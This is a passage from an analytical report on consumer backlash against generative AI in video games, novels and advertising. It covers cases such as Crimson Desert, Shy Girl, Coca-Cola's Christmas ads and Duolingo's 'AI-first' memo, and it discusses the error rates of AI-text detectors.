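Pearl Abyss reported 4 million copies sold by 1 April, so about half of them sold after the first day, when the paintings were already in the news. According to Jishnu (2026), analysts in May expected the game to bring in 511 billion won, more than twice the 2026 forecast for *Black Desert*, the company's older hit. The outcry may still have put some buyers off, but nobody knows how many copies Pearl Abyss would have sold without it.

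Pearl Abyss kept its promise to replace the generated paintings. CPG's *Crimson Desert patch swaps AI-made paintings for studio-created art* reported that a large update replaced them with work by the studio's own artists. Players can check the paintings they photographed, but they can't tell whether the promised audit found everything. It is also unclear how much Pearl Abyss conceded. If it had always meant to replace the images, as it said, players only got it to carry out its existing plan.

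*Crimson Desert* had mixed reviews on Steam at launch, but its rating later rose to "very positive" and sales approached 5 million, according to Tech4Gamers' *Crimson Desert Removes AI Art, Replaces It With Hand-Drawn Paintings*. Replacing the AI art probably had little to do with this, because Pearl Abyss also fixed other things players disliked, such as the very hard bosses. In November 2026, the game was nominated for Best Community Support at The Game Awards (Kicevski, 2026, *Crimson Desert Earns a Best Community Support Nomination at The Game Awards*).

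### 1666 Amsterdam promises a game without AI assets

Panache Digital Games, a Montreal studio founded by *Assassin's Creed* director Patrice Désilets, faced the same complaint before its new game went on sale. In June 2026 it released a free half-hour prologue to *1666: Amsterdam*. Players soon noticed AI-generated portraits in the prologue, as well as AI-generated cover art. The studio replied that it had "over a dozen talented and experienced artists" and that early versions of some assets had got into the release, according to OpenCritic's *1666*. It apologised "for any upset caused" and promised that neither the early access version nor the full game would contain AI-generated assets.

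PC Gamer's *Once again players are right to suspect AI was used* argued that a studio which generates an image and then has an artist replace it has still used AI to make the game. It also mocked the suggestion that Panache was shocked to find generated assets in its own demo. Panache gave the same explanation as Sandfall and Pearl Abyss had, that placeholders were left in by accident. This does happen, but a studio caught using AI on purpose would have every reason to say the same.

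The promise covers everything Panache adds later as well as the replacement of the portraits, but it still allows the studio to use AI for early drafts. Early access had not begun by September 2026, so nobody could yet check whether Panache had kept its word. The prologue was free, so the harsh comments it drew on Steam could not reduce its sales, but they lost the studio goodwill and perhaps some later buyers.

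### Larian stops using AI for concept art

Larian Studios, the maker of *Baldur's Gate 3*, gave up a use of AI that players would never have seen in a finished game. In December 2025 its chief executive, Swen Vincke, told Bloomberg that Larian's developers used AI tools to explore ideas, prepare presentations and write placeholder text. PC Gamer reported that Bloomberg's account also included concept art, the early drawings that settle how a character or place will look. The evidence was Vincke's own description of how the studio worked, and no player had found a generated image.

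Vincke first defended the practice, saying that Larian's artists used AI only to explore ideas and drew the concept art themselves. The studio had 72 artists, including 23 concept artists, and was hiring more. On 9 January 2026, Vincke changed course in a public question session on Reddit. According to *Larian will not use AI for Divinity concept art* (Kicevski, 2026), the studio's next game, *Divinity*, would contain no generated art, and Larian's artists would stop using generative tools during concept work so that there was "no room for doubt".

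The reversal came within a month of a public defence, which is good evidence that the outcry caused it. But it was narrow. Gamereactor reported that Larian still planned to try AI in other departments and hoped it would speed up development. Players will be able to look for generated art in *Divinity*, but they can't see whether an artist used AI to try out ideas before drawing. For that, they will have to trust Larian's account or rely on its staff to speak up.

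### Postal: Bullet Paradise is cancelled

On 3 December 2025, Running With Scissors, the company behind the violent *Postal* shooting games, announced that it would publish a new *Postal* game by another studio, Goonswarm Games. Fans who watched the trailer accused Goonswarm of using AI. Push Square also found the voices and the art between gameplay scenes suspect. Running With Scissors at first defended the developer, and later apologised for replies that had insulted fans.

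Within two days Running With Scissors had cancelled the *Postal* game. Its founder, Vince Desi, said fans strongly believed elements of the game were "very likely AI-generated", and that this had done "extreme damage" to the company's brand. The publisher also said that "trust in the development team is broken", according to Outlook Respawn. Goonswarm, the developer, denied using AI-generated art, though Insider Gaming reported that it changed its story before closing. According to PC Gamer, the studio blamed its closure on threats, insults and mockery, and lamented the loss of six years' work.

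Of all these makers, Goonswarm lost the most, on weaker evidence than players had against Sandfall or Pearl Abyss. It never confirmed that the game contained generated art, and people are poor at recognising such work, as the experiment with *Super Mario Bros.* levels found. The evidence may have mattered less than who decided whether to cancel the game. Running With Scissors had a long-running series to protect and had not developed this game itself, so it could end the row by cancelling the game and lose relatively little, an option Goonswarm did not have.

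The cancellation lasted, but it went further than labels or replacement art could have. It also gave other studios reason to worry about being falsely accused. New York magazine, quoted in Slashdot's *Do Gamers Hate AI?*, noted that players had also turned on games made without generative AI.

### Tomb Raider and the unclear disclosure

When pre-orders opened in June 2026 for *Tomb Raider: Legacy of Atlantis*, a remake of the first game in the series, players noticed a statement on its Steam page that the developers had used AI for "early exploration and temporary development content". The developer, Crystal Dynamics, added that people had "either replaced or refined" any AI-assisted assets. Some fans swore off the game, and others pointed out that the company had repeatedly laid off staff.

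Crystal Dynamics responded that AI helped its teams try out ideas faster and that "all finished content in the final product is human-crafted". Techdirt's *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* (2026) questions this response because Valve's rewritten disclosure form doesn't cover AI used only behind the scenes. If people made everything in the finished game and its marketing, Crystal Dynamics didn't need to disclose anything.

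The word "refined" may explain the contradiction. An artist could start with a generated picture of a temple and repaint parts of it. Crystal Dynamics might call the result human-crafted, while a player who objects to AI might call it generated art with some corrections. Or the company may have disclosed more than it had to. Its statement doesn't settle which is true, so buyers who want to avoid generated art can't tell whether this game contains any.

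Crystal Dynamics explained itself but announced no change. The game is due out on 12 February 2027, according to Wccftech's *Tomb Raider* (2026), so there are no full sales figures yet to show whether the people who talked of a boycott followed through.

### What separated the outcomes

How easily makers could give up AI depended on how they had used it. Posters, paintings and portraits are small parts of a game, and an artist can replace them without touching the rest. Larian only needed to change how some of its artists prepared their drawings. The AI work in *Vapor World: Over the Mind*, an action game from the developer ALIVE Inc, was harder to replace because it included the voices and cutscenes, the filmed scenes that tell the story. Replacing those means hiring actors and remaking whole scenes.

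More than 100,000 people had wishlisted *Vapor World* on Steam before it launched in early access on 18 August 2026. By the next day, only 25% of its reviews were positive, and many of the reviews mentioned AI, according to GamesRadar+'s *After 25% positive Steam reviews, Soulslike dev realizes people hate AI slop*. Its director, Young Kim, admitted to underestimating the reaction and wrote that if players saw a lack of effort, "that is a fair reading of what is on screen".

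Quality therefore seems to matter a great deal. Players could enjoy *Clair Obscur* without noticing a poster on a pillar, but they couldn't play through *Vapor World*'s story without hearing the generated voices. The makers of a good game also have time to fix mistakes, because people who already like it want to keep playing.

Disclosing the use of AI gave less protection than one might expect. ALIVE and Crystal Dynamics both disclosed it and were attacked anyway, while Pearl Abyss sold 2 million copies before admitting that it had used AI. These cases make it seem less likely that studios will label their games voluntarily. Sandfall did lose two awards for concealing its use of AI, but only because one organiser had a strict rule and enforced it.

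Whether a game was on sale also affected how its maker responded. Pearl Abyss could hardly withdraw a game that 2 million people had bought, but it could update it. Running With Scissors had no customers to refund and could abandon its game at once. Crystal Dynamics did not give in to critics, though its game was also unreleased.

Larger studios survive a backlash more easily, since they have other income and artists who can redo the work, but a studio's size doesn't reliably predict whether it will concede. Larian, a large and successful studio, changed its plans, perhaps because it cares more about its reputation with players than about a minor tool. These explanations are all tentative, because there are so few cases and all of them made the news.

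### A small share of buyers can be enough

One view is that the loudest critics are a small share of buyers and that studios would do better to ignore them. *Crimson Desert* supports this view, since millions of people bought it during the outcry or soon after. Reviewers also rarely mentioned AI in the Steam reviews that Bazzaz and Cooper collected.

But a studio can have good reason to change a game to satisfy a small minority. Suppose it expects to sell a million copies at $50, and 1% of buyers would refuse the game because of 20 generated paintings. The studio would lose $500,000 in sales, before the store takes its share. If an artist charges $1,000 per painting, replacing them all costs $20,000. The studio should replace the paintings, even though 99% of its buyers don't mind them.

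The same calculation explains why studios rarely promise to give up AI altogether. If AI saves the studio $2 million across the whole game, giving it up makes financial sense only if the studio expects to lose at least 4% of buyers by using it. Game Oracle estimated a far larger sales penalty, but a studio that doubts the estimate may reasonably keep using AI.

Studios also have to decide how to respond before they know how many players they will lose. Running With Scissors cancelled its game before any customer could buy it, and Larian changed its plans while *Divinity* was still in development. Neither had lost sales of the game in question. Both acted on what they feared players would do, and King found that companies facing earlier boycotts often did the same. Some studios avoid the risk from the start. Pocketpair, which made the hit game *Palworld*, doesn't use generative AI because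 "gamers don't want it", according to a GamesRadar+ headline.

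## The withdrawal of the novel Shy Girl and the certificates for human-written books

A publisher can't settle doubts about who wrote a novel by replacing part of it, as a game studio can replace a generated painting, because the prose is what it sells. In March 2026 Hachette Book Group, one of the largest publishers in the United States, cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after months of claims that AI had written much of it. It was apparently the first novel that a major publisher withdrew over evidence of AI use, according to a New York Times report quoted in The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*. The author denies using AI, and how the book was written is still disputed.

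### From self-published success to cancellation

Mia Ballard self-published *Shy Girl* in February 2025. The novel is about a lonely woman in debt who agrees to live as a rich man's pet. It gained readers online, and Hachette bought the rights. Its British arm released the book in November 2025, and its Orbit imprint planned an American edition for April 2026.

Some readers suspected that the novel was written with AI. A Reddit user who claimed to be a book editor pointed out that almost every noun had an adjective in front of it, descriptions came in lists of three, and certain words kept recurring. Wall's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* dates this post to mid-2025, while other accounts put it in January 2026. That month, a user of Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, posted what became the novel's most popular review there. It opened with "I am quite certain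 that this was written by ChatGPT", according to University Observer's *Typing or prompting?*. A YouTube critic then called the book "AI slop" in a video of more than two hours, which had 1.2 million views by March.

The Daily Dot's *The book is dead* reproduced Ballard's reply in the comments under the video, where she wrote, "I did not use AI to write this book." She said she couldn't afford a professional editor, so someone in her writing group had edited an early version and changed a lot of the wording. She later realised that this person might have put parts of it through an AI tool. She also said that Hachette's edition did not have the editing faults that the video criticised. Critics on Reddit asked why she would have accepted such large changes to her own style, and noted that she never named the editor.

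Max Spero, the founder of Pangram, which makes AI-detection software, tested the novel, and the result suggested that AI had generated 78% of it. The New York Times ran its own analysis with several detectors and found patterns it considered typical of AI prose, including gaps in logic and too many melodramatic adjectives. The Times took its evidence to Hachette on 19 March 2026. Later that day Hachette announced that it would cancel the American edition and stop selling the British one, according to the Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question*. Ballard told the Times that her name was "ruined for something I didn't even personally do" and that she was taking legal action.

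### What readers did and what the newspaper did

Readers had complained for months with no visible result, and Hachette acted on the day the Times contacted it. The timing suggests that the newspaper's inquiry prompted the cancellation, though Hachette's account leaves this uncertain. *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated* (Somers, 2026) reports Hachette's statement that Orbit "decided to cancel the book…prior to article". By that account, Orbit decided before the article came out, but not necessarily before the Times got in touch.

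Hachette also said it had carried out a "thorough and lengthy review of the text". If that description is accurate, the review must have taken more than an afternoon, so it began before the Times called, and readers' complaints most likely prompted it. Publishers Weekly reported that the publishing consultant Thad McIlroy found it hard to believe that nobody at Hachette had known about the online discussions, since publishers buy self-published books largely because people are talking about them. But Hachette has not explained what the review involved, and in April the Authors Guild was still asking whether Ballard had been able to respond to it.

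The readers found and publicized the pattern, and the Times would probably have had no story without them. But they had little leverage over Hachette, because the British edition had sold only 1,800 print copies, according to Futurism's *Plot Twist*. The YouTube video had more than 600 views for every copy sold. A major newspaper could embarrass Hachette in front of authors, agents and booksellers, whose trust the publisher needs. This fits King's finding that press attention influences companies more than lost sales do.

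Hachette also had a legal motive. American copyright law does not protect machine-generated text, so a publisher may not have exclusive rights to all of a partly generated novel. Standard contracts also require authors to promise that the text is original to them, and the Authors Guild warns that a publisher may be able to end the contract if an author hides more than a minimal amount of AI text. These concerns could have led Hachette to cancel the book even if its customers hadn't minded, but they don't explain why it waited until the Times called.

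### Suspicion based on style

Viewers used the same kind of evidence against the YouTuber Hank Green after a video on 29 July 2026. They picked out language that they associated with ChatGPT and accused him of using it to write the script. According to Axios' *The AI perception bubble*, Green denied this but admitted to relying on AI too much for research, and later published a personal policy that restricts its use. The viewers won a concession, though they may have been wrong about the script. They may also have noticed AI's influence on his writing, since a writer who reads a chatbot's answers all day might pick up some of its phrasing.

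People are poor at telling whether a human or a machine wrote a short passage. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and Edinburgh Napier University had GPT-4.1 rewrite excerpts of about a hundred words from detective novels by Agatha Christie and Dorothy L. Sayers. They showed 119 people pairs of excerpts and asked which one the machine had written. The participants chose correctly for 297 of 595 pairs, or 49.9%, no better than guessing.

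The critics of *Shy Girl* had a whole novel to judge, which is much easier than judging a hundred-word excerpt. One of them reported that the word "sharp" appears 186 times, a habit that no excerpt of that length could reveal. But repetition is also a common fault in human writing, especially in a book that never had a professional editor.

Simple computer programs did far better than people on the detective stories. The best one classified about 98% of the excerpts correctly from their words alone, because GPT-4.1 tended to replace plain words such as "said" with "remarked" or "responded". The test was favourable to the programs because it used only one AI model and two authors of the same period, but it shows that software can pick up differences that readers miss.

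### How detectors make mistakes

A commercial detector is itself an AI model, trained to recognise statistical patterns common in generated text, such as sentence rhythm, range of vocabulary and how predictable each word is. Polished human prose has many of the same patterns because chatbots were trained on it. A careful writer may therefore be more likely to set off a detector than a clumsy one.

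The Authors Guild gave five detectors ten of its own articles for *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026). The articles were from 2022 or earlier, before generative AI was widely available, so the correct score for every one was 0%.

| Detector | Lowest score | Highest score | Articles scored above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidekicker.ai | 71% | 100% | 10 |
| ZeroGPT | 5.3% | 76.3% | 4 |
| Grammarly | 0% | 9% | 0 |
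| Originality.ai | 0% | 1% | 0 |
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 0 |

So the choice of detector matters a lot. An obituary of the writer Joan Didion scored 66% on ZeroGPT and 0% on Pangram. But the test is too small to show that Pangram is safe to use on authors' work. A detector that wrongly flagged one human-written article in ten would still make no mistakes on ten articles about 35% of the time. The articles were also news items, not fiction. The Guild did not check whether the tools could recognise AI text, so a program that always returned 0% would have had a perfect score.

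Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing industry, thinks much of the distrust of AI detection is out of date. She argues in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (Friedman, 2026) that people who call detection inaccurate usually haven't used the paid version of Pangram, which most agents and publishers use, or have tested only short passages. Pangram says it would rather miss some AI text than accuse a human writer.

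Even a small error rate can produce many wrongful accusations, because most of the books that go through a detector may be honest. The share of accusations that are wrong is

f × H / (f × H + c × A)

H is the number of human-written manuscripts, and A is the number with substantial AI text. The detector mistakenly flags a share f of the human-written manuscripts, which is its false-positive rate, and catches a share c of the AI manuscripts.

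A detector that wrongly flags only 1% of human-written books can still be wrong about half of the authors it flags if few books contain AI text. Suppose, for illustration, that publishers check 10,000 manuscripts, 500 of which contain AI text, and that the detector wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones and catches 90% of the others. It will flag 95 authors who didn't use AI and 450 who did, so about one accusation in six is wrong. If only 100 of the manuscripts contain AI text, it will flag 99 authors who didn't use AI and 90 who did, so just over half of the accused are innocent.

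The result depends heavily on the assumed false-positive rate of 1%. At a rate of one in 10,000, the same check would wrongly flag about one author. Publishers who use detectors need to know which rate is closer to the truth for novels, and they can't learn that from a test on ten articles.

Pangram attributed 78% of the text of *Shy Girl* to AI, but that figure is not the probability that Ballard cheated. Scattered errors are unlikely to add up to so much of a book. However, an author whose natural style resembles AI prose probably writes that way in every chapter, so a detector could make the same error throughout. Detectors also cannot show who added generated text, so even a perfectly accurate score could not settle whether Ballard or her editor was responsible.

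Other institutions have defended work against similar evidence. In 2026 readers noticed that "The Serpent in the Grove", one of five winning stories in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, scored 100% on the AI detector Pangram. The Commonwealth Foundation and the magazine *Granta*, which published the story, stood by it and pointed out that detectors are imperfect, but the foundation began to review how it selects winners.

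### How an author gets a Human Authored certificate

If suspicion is unreliable, honest writers need another way to reassure readers. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced its Human Authored certificate for members in January 2025 and opened it to all authors published in the United States in March 2026. Publishers Weekly (2026) reported that more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles by then.

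An author first opens an account. The Guild has already verified its members' identities, but other authors must pass an identity check by an outside company and pay $10 for each title. The author then signs a licence agreement, which includes a legally binding promise that the text is human-written. The Guild issues a registration number and a mark to print on the cover or copyright page, and lists the book in a public database where readers can check whether the mark is genuine. Authors need special permission to certify more than ten titles a year.

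The promise allows a very small amount of AI-generated text. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* gives more detailed rules:

| Use of AI | Can the book carry the mark? |
|---|---|
| Correcting spelling and grammar word by word | Yes |
| Making an index or suggesting a title | Yes |
| Outlining and brainstorming | Yes, but only at a very high level |
| Developing characters and plot | No, even if no AI text remains |
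| Rewriting whole sentences | No |
| Cover art | No |

The Guild doesn't test manuscripts, because it knows of no truly reliable way to do so. It relies instead on the threat of legal action. An author who lies breaks the licence, infringes the Guild's trademark, and may defraud buyers. The Guild asks readers to report misuse and expects to need at least one employee to look for it. It can press retailers to take down a book that uses the mark dishonestly, or sue the author.

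For books published in the United Kingdom, the Guild sends authors to the Society of Authors, the country's largest writers' union, which has its own logo for human-authored books. Hachette's British edition of *Shy Girl* would therefore have come under the Society, and the American edition under the Guild. Both organisations represent writers, whereas Books by People, which started in Britain in 2025, deals with publishers and offers them a stamp for their covers and a listing in a public directory.

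### Whether the author's word is enough

Human authorship remains a credence quality under this scheme, since readers cannot verify it even after reading the book, but the certificate makes lying more expensive. Suppose the certificate would earn a dishonest author an extra $500 in sales, and losing a lawsuit would cost the author $50,000. Lying would then be profitable on average if the chance of losing a lawsuit were below 1%. The chance may well be that low, because the Guild itself doubts that anyone can prove AI use from the text.

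The Guild rejects the criticism that this is only an honour system, pointing out that publishers also rely on authors' promises without verifying them before signing a contract. This is true, but those promises did not protect Hachette. A binding promise mainly determines who pays after someone discovers the truth, while a reader in a bookshop wants to know before buying the book.

The limit of ten titles a year is more useful against mass production. The romance author Coral Hart has written 370 novels with AI since 2025 and advises other authors not to disclose their use of it, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). An author working at that speed could certify only a few of their books under one identity. But the limit doesn't stop an author who has one generated novel and hopes to sell it to a large publisher.

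*Shy Girl* is a harder case for the Guild's certification. If Ballard's account is true, she could have signed the agreement in good faith before she learned what her editor might have done. The Guild would then have certified a novel containing AI text without anyone having lied. Authors can only vouch for what they know, and most books are the work of several people.

The mark is most informative when an identifiable author with a reputation to lose uses it. Its absence means little, because the 5,000 certified titles are a tiny part of what people have written. According to *The detection wars* (Lynch, 2026), Orna Ross, director of the Alliance of Independent Authors, does not think certifying writing as "human-made" should be the priority.

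The certificate's value also depends on how much readers care whether a person wrote the book. In a Gartner survey reported by Axios, half of American consumers said they preferred brands that don't use generative AI in advertising and other content. But neither this survey nor Schilke and Reimann's experiments on trust show what readers would pay for a human-written novel, and Goya's sales show that people's stated views can be a poor guide to what they buy.

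### New checks and contracts in 2026

After *Shy Girl*, agents and publishers began to act before readers could complain. In July 2026 Minotaur Books, part of Macmillan, won a 14-way auction for two books by Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in Texas, in a deal worth more than $2 million. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) reports that Falade's agents withdrew his first novel within days because they could no longer establish how he had written it. KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026) reports that, according to his agent, Falade gave conflicting answers about AI after an editor raised concerns.

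Falade denies using AI for anything except research, which would not disqualify a book from the Guild's certificate. Plagiarism Today notes that the agents gave up a commission of at least $300,000, so they probably had serious doubts, but they never said that AI had written the book. Falade and Ballard, who are both Black, have each suggested that race affected how people treated them. That is hard to test, but judgements based on style leave plenty of room for prejudice.

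Plagiarism Today advised writers to protect themselves by keeping their notes and drafts. Doing so did not stop Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's agent from withdrawing her first novel in November 2026, after a British publisher raised concerns about AI. The publisher was reportedly Cornerstone, a part of Penguin Random House that had run the manuscript through Pangram. O'Connor Mertens produced eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plotting plans. According to a letter posted by Kathleen Schmidt, the agent told colleagues that O'Connor Mertens had denied using AI and that the agency's client agreement prohibited it.

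Friedman argues that drafts prove little, because a writer can feed them to a chatbot and ask it to fix the plot or the pacing. Drafts can also count against an author. The Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien lost his Canadian publisher, Les Éditions du Boréal, after it found evidence of AI use in early versions of a novel that had been longlisted for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary award. The German publisher Rowohlt then cancelled its 2027 edition, citing undisclosed AI use, Entangled Text reported. An honest author who has lost a publisher's trust may therefore have no way to win it back.

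These cases can make the industry look more suspicious than it is. *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts* (Friedman, 2026) says the panic writers express online bears little resemblance to what happens at agencies and publishers.

Publishers have also changed their general rules. Penguin Random House, whose contracts require "original" work, has trained its editors to discuss limits on AI with authors and openly uses detection software. Publishers in Austria rejected an "AI-free" sticker as unworkable and adopted a model contract that requires authors to disclose AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). The Canadian union, by contrast, now offers the Human Authored mark to its almost 3,000 members. Unlike a sticker, a disclosure clause lets an editor ask how an author used AI, but readers learn the answer only if the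 publisher passes it on.

Contracts alone don't prevent AI use. In November 2026 the publisher Tor withdrew the cover of a novel by Ilona Andrews after confirming that it contained AI-generated art, although Tor's contracts with both the author and the artist prohibited this. Outsiders still did the checking, as players had done with games. Two artists had pointed out the art in Instagram comments, according to Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI* (2026). Andrews now plans to ask for the project files for all commissioned art.

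The Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Publishers* (2026) addresses both detectors and undisclosed AI use. The Guild says publishers should never cancel a book based on accusations or a detector alone, and should give authors a full chance to defend themselves. It also wants publishers to get written permission before putting a manuscript into a consumer chatbot, and to limit AI editing to basic spelling and grammar checks.

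Publishers have been less strict about their own use of AI. Hachette says it uses AI for "operational" tasks, such as short marketing texts, but not for "creative" ones. According to The A.V. Club's *Read This*, bestselling authors told *Wired* anonymously that large publishers were forcing AI tools into their work, with results that included invented quotations. Readers' anger has made it riskier for authors to submit AI-generated prose, but it has done much less to limit publishers' own use of AI.

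## Coca-Cola, McDonald's and Duolingo under attack for using AI

Readers can refuse to buy an AI-generated novel, but viewers who dislike an AI-generated Coca-Cola commercial can only complain or give up a drink that tastes the same as before. Users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, could reject the AI content more easily, because the AI-made lessons were part of the product and they could delete it in seconds. The companies also responded differently. Coca-Cola defended its AI commercials for two Christmases, McDonald's in the Netherlands withdrew one after three days, and Duolingo's chief executive clarified an unpopular announcement without withdrawing it.

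### Coca-Cola remakes its Christmas commercial twice

Coca-Cola's best-known Christmas commercial since 1995 has been "Holidays Are Coming", in which a convoy of red lorries drives through the snow. In 2024 the company remade it with generative AI, and many viewers found the generated people unsettling. Digiday's *Future of TV Briefing* described the remake as one of a series of AI advertisements that people had panned that year, starting with one for Toys "R" Us.

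Coca-Cola released two more AI versions in November 2025, made with the studios Silverside and Secret Level. They featured animals, which avoided the problem with human faces. MediaPost's *What Marketers Can Learn From Backlash To Coke AI Ads* lists this among the changes the company said it had made after the first round of criticism. It was a small concession, because the ads were still made with AI and some people had wanted human artists. Critics soon noticed that the lorries looked different between shots.

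Coca-Cola's marketing chief told the Wall Street Journal that the new AI commercial was cheaper and had taken around a month, while earlier ones needed a year's notice. In *Coca‑Cola Refreshes Givers of the Season, Embraces AI-Powered Storytelling* (2025), the company also emphasised how quickly its teams could now make versions for different countries. Jeff Sherman, who runs a marketing agency, told MediaPost that a large holiday production can cost $1 million to $3 million and that AI can cut this by 60–70%. That saving of $600,000 to $2.1 million is small for Coca-Cola, so speed and a wish to look innovative may have mattered more.

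Islam ElDessouky, who oversees Coca-Cola's creative strategy, dismissed the criticism as "noise" in an interview with Food Dive. He called the commercial "one of our top-tested ads in history" and said, "We're going to keep going at it".

### What the test scores can show

The test results support ElDessouky. System1, which sells advertisement testing, shows commercials to a panel and converts the panel's emotional reactions into a star rating meant to predict long-term sales growth. Only 1% of advertisements get five stars or more, according to LBBOnline (2023), and the highest possible score is 5.9. The original "Holidays Are Coming" scored 5.9 in 2023, as did the AI versions in 2024 and 2025. MediaPost reported that the only negative emotion in the 2024 test was contempt, which 3% of viewers felt.

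The reaction online was very different. A student newspaper at Seton Hall University reported an estimated 10,000 likes and 160,000 dislikes for the 2025 commercial on YouTube. The most popular comment called it "the most profitable commercial in Pepsi's history". ContentGrip's *Coca-Cola's AI holiday ad sparks backlash again* cites figures from the media-monitoring firm CARMA showing that the positive share of social media comments about Coca-Cola fell from 23.8% to 10.2% after the release. The negative share rose only from 31.4% to 32%, so the commercial seems to have reduced praise for Coca-Cola more than it increased criticism.

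People who voted on YouTube chose to watch and react, often after hearing about the row, while System1 recruited its panel. The panel is therefore a better guide to ordinary viewers, but its score is weak evidence of how they felt about AI. They may have been responding to the lorries, the jingle and thirty years of memories, and some in 2024 may not have realised they were watching a new version. A score at the very top of the scale can also hide a modest decline.

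Forrester's *Coca-Cola's AI-Generated Holiday Ads Approach A Creative Tipping Point* says viewers in the 2024 test were not told about the AI, and argues that knowing about it changes how people react. Few people in the 2025 test mentioned AI, and System1's *AI or No AI, Coke Gets the Christmas Love* said Coca-Cola was wise not to bring it up in the commercial. But The Grocer reported that the commercial showed the words "Created with Real Magic AI" on screen. Either System1 tested a version without the label or hardly anyone paid attention to it.

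The same commercial scored worse with younger viewers, who did notice the AI. In System1's *4 Festive Themes from 2025*, men in Generation Z, roughly those born between the late 1990s and early 2010s, gave it 2.2 stars, and women gave it 2.5. Their most common complaint was that AI had made it, and some said brands should pay "actual artists". This is the strongest evidence that AI itself hurt the commercial, although young viewers may also care less about the 1995 original. Even with a perfect score from the general public, Coca-Cola has reason to worry, because it hopes to sell drinks to these viewers for decades.

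None of these figures measures sales. ElDessouky mentioned good "business results" but gave no numbers, and a star rating is only a forecast.

### A Christmas commercial without AI

In November 2026 Coca-Cola launched "Enjoy Joy", a commercial about friends and family celebrating together. Kelly (2026), in *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign*, described the ad as a change of direction after the backlash. Reason Why's *Coca-Cola renuncia a la IA en su anuncio de Navidad* (2026) reported that the company had dropped AI because the public's response had been lukewarm.

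Coca-Cola has not given that explanation. Its announcement, *It's Beginning to Look a Lot Like Coca‑Cola* (2026), doesn't mention AI and covers only the United States. In 2025 the company had run a more traditional commercial, "A Holiday Memory", alongside the AI ones, so part of the change was leaving the AI films out. There were other reasons to drop them. A System1 executive had warned in 2025 that the novelty of AI advertising wears off quickly, and said that rerunning the 1995 original would have avoided the backlash.

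Coca-Cola hadn't given up AI advertising. A few months earlier, its Fanta brand had introduced a set of horror characters for Halloween with a trailer made by an AI studio, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Can AI help Fanta build the next horror universe?* The trailer drew familiar criticism, with Foley (2026) asking in *Fanta's AI slop Halloween advert is a real horror show* whether it was even worse than the Coca-Cola Christmas commercial.

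Critics probably had some influence on the 2026 Christmas campaign, since Coca-Cola had promised to keep using AI and then stopped. But the change came a year after the outcry and applied to one campaign. Coca-Cola may have decided that AI suits new monsters better than a Christmas tradition. The University of Mississippi's *Ole Miss Study Explores Why Some AI Ads Fail While Others Succeed* (2026) similarly reports that advertisers' use of AI should match an ad's theme and purpose. It contrasts the mocked 2025 commercial with Create Real Magic, a Coca-Cola project from 2023 that was built around AI and that people enjoyed.

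### McDonald's withdraws an advertisement in three days

McDonald's Netherlands published a 45-second AI-generated commercial on YouTube on 6 December 2025 and made it private on 9 December, iAfrica reported. The ad called Christmas "the most terrible time of the year", showed Santa stuck in traffic and a cyclist slipping in the snow, and suggested hiding in a McDonald's until January. One viewer wrote that it had "single-handedly ruined my Christmas spirit".

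McDonald's explanation was mostly about the commercial's message. It said social media comments and international press coverage had shown that for many guests the season was "the most wonderful time of the year" (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). People had complained about both the AI and the gloomy joke, so it is unclear which led McDonald's to withdraw the commercial. A cheerful AI commercial might have stayed on air, as Coca-Cola's did.

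Withdrawing the commercial was a real concession, but McDonald's made no promise about future ones. It called the episode "an important learning" as it explored "the effective use of AI". The Dutch video was on YouTube for only three days, which would be far too short to show up in restaurant sales, so the company was almost certainly reacting to the publicity, as the companies King studied often did.

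Melanie Bridge, who runs the production company The Sweetshop, defended the commercial by stressing how much work had gone into it, according to eWeek's *McDonald's Pulls 'Creepy' AI Christmas Ad After Backlash*. Her defence was unlikely to win over viewers who disliked the result, and it weakens the argument that AI saves labour.

McDonald's had less reason than Coca-Cola to resist the backlash. Its commercial was new, so nobody had fond memories of it, and one national branch could drop it without disrupting a worldwide campaign.

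### Duolingo goes "AI-first"

On 28 April 2025 Duolingo published a memo in which its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, told staff that the company would be "AI-first". It would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do, and teams could hire only if they couldn't automate more of their work. Two days later Duolingo announced 148 new language courses built with the help of generative AI.

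Users responded by posting about deleting the app, some giving up years-long streaks of daily practice. They objected to the treatment of contractors and feared that the lessons would get worse. In May Duolingo temporarily removed the posts from its TikTok and Instagram accounts, which had millions of followers. Von Ahn then wrote that he did not see AI as replacing what employees did and that the company was still hiring at the same speed. This reassured employees, but the memo's plan was about contractors, and he did not withdraw it.

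Duolingo reports how many people use the app each day, so the outcry can be compared with what users did:

| Quarter | Daily users (millions) | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | 34.1 | 59% |
| July–September 2024 | 37.2 | 54% |
| October–December 2024 | 40.5 | 51% |
| January–March 2025 | 46.6 | 49% |
| April–June 2025 | 47.7 | 40% |
| July–September 2025 | 50.5 | 36% |
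| October–December 2025 | 52.7 | 30% |

Duolingo's user numbers never fell from one quarter to the next, but growth slowed sharply in the quarter of the memo. Von Ahn partly blamed the backlash, telling investors in August 2025 that growth had come in near the bottom of the company's forecast because he had talked about AI without giving enough context. Executives rarely volunteer that their own words drove customers away, so the admission is fairly credible. It was also a convenient explanation, since a passing social media row worries investors less than a market that is running out of new learners.

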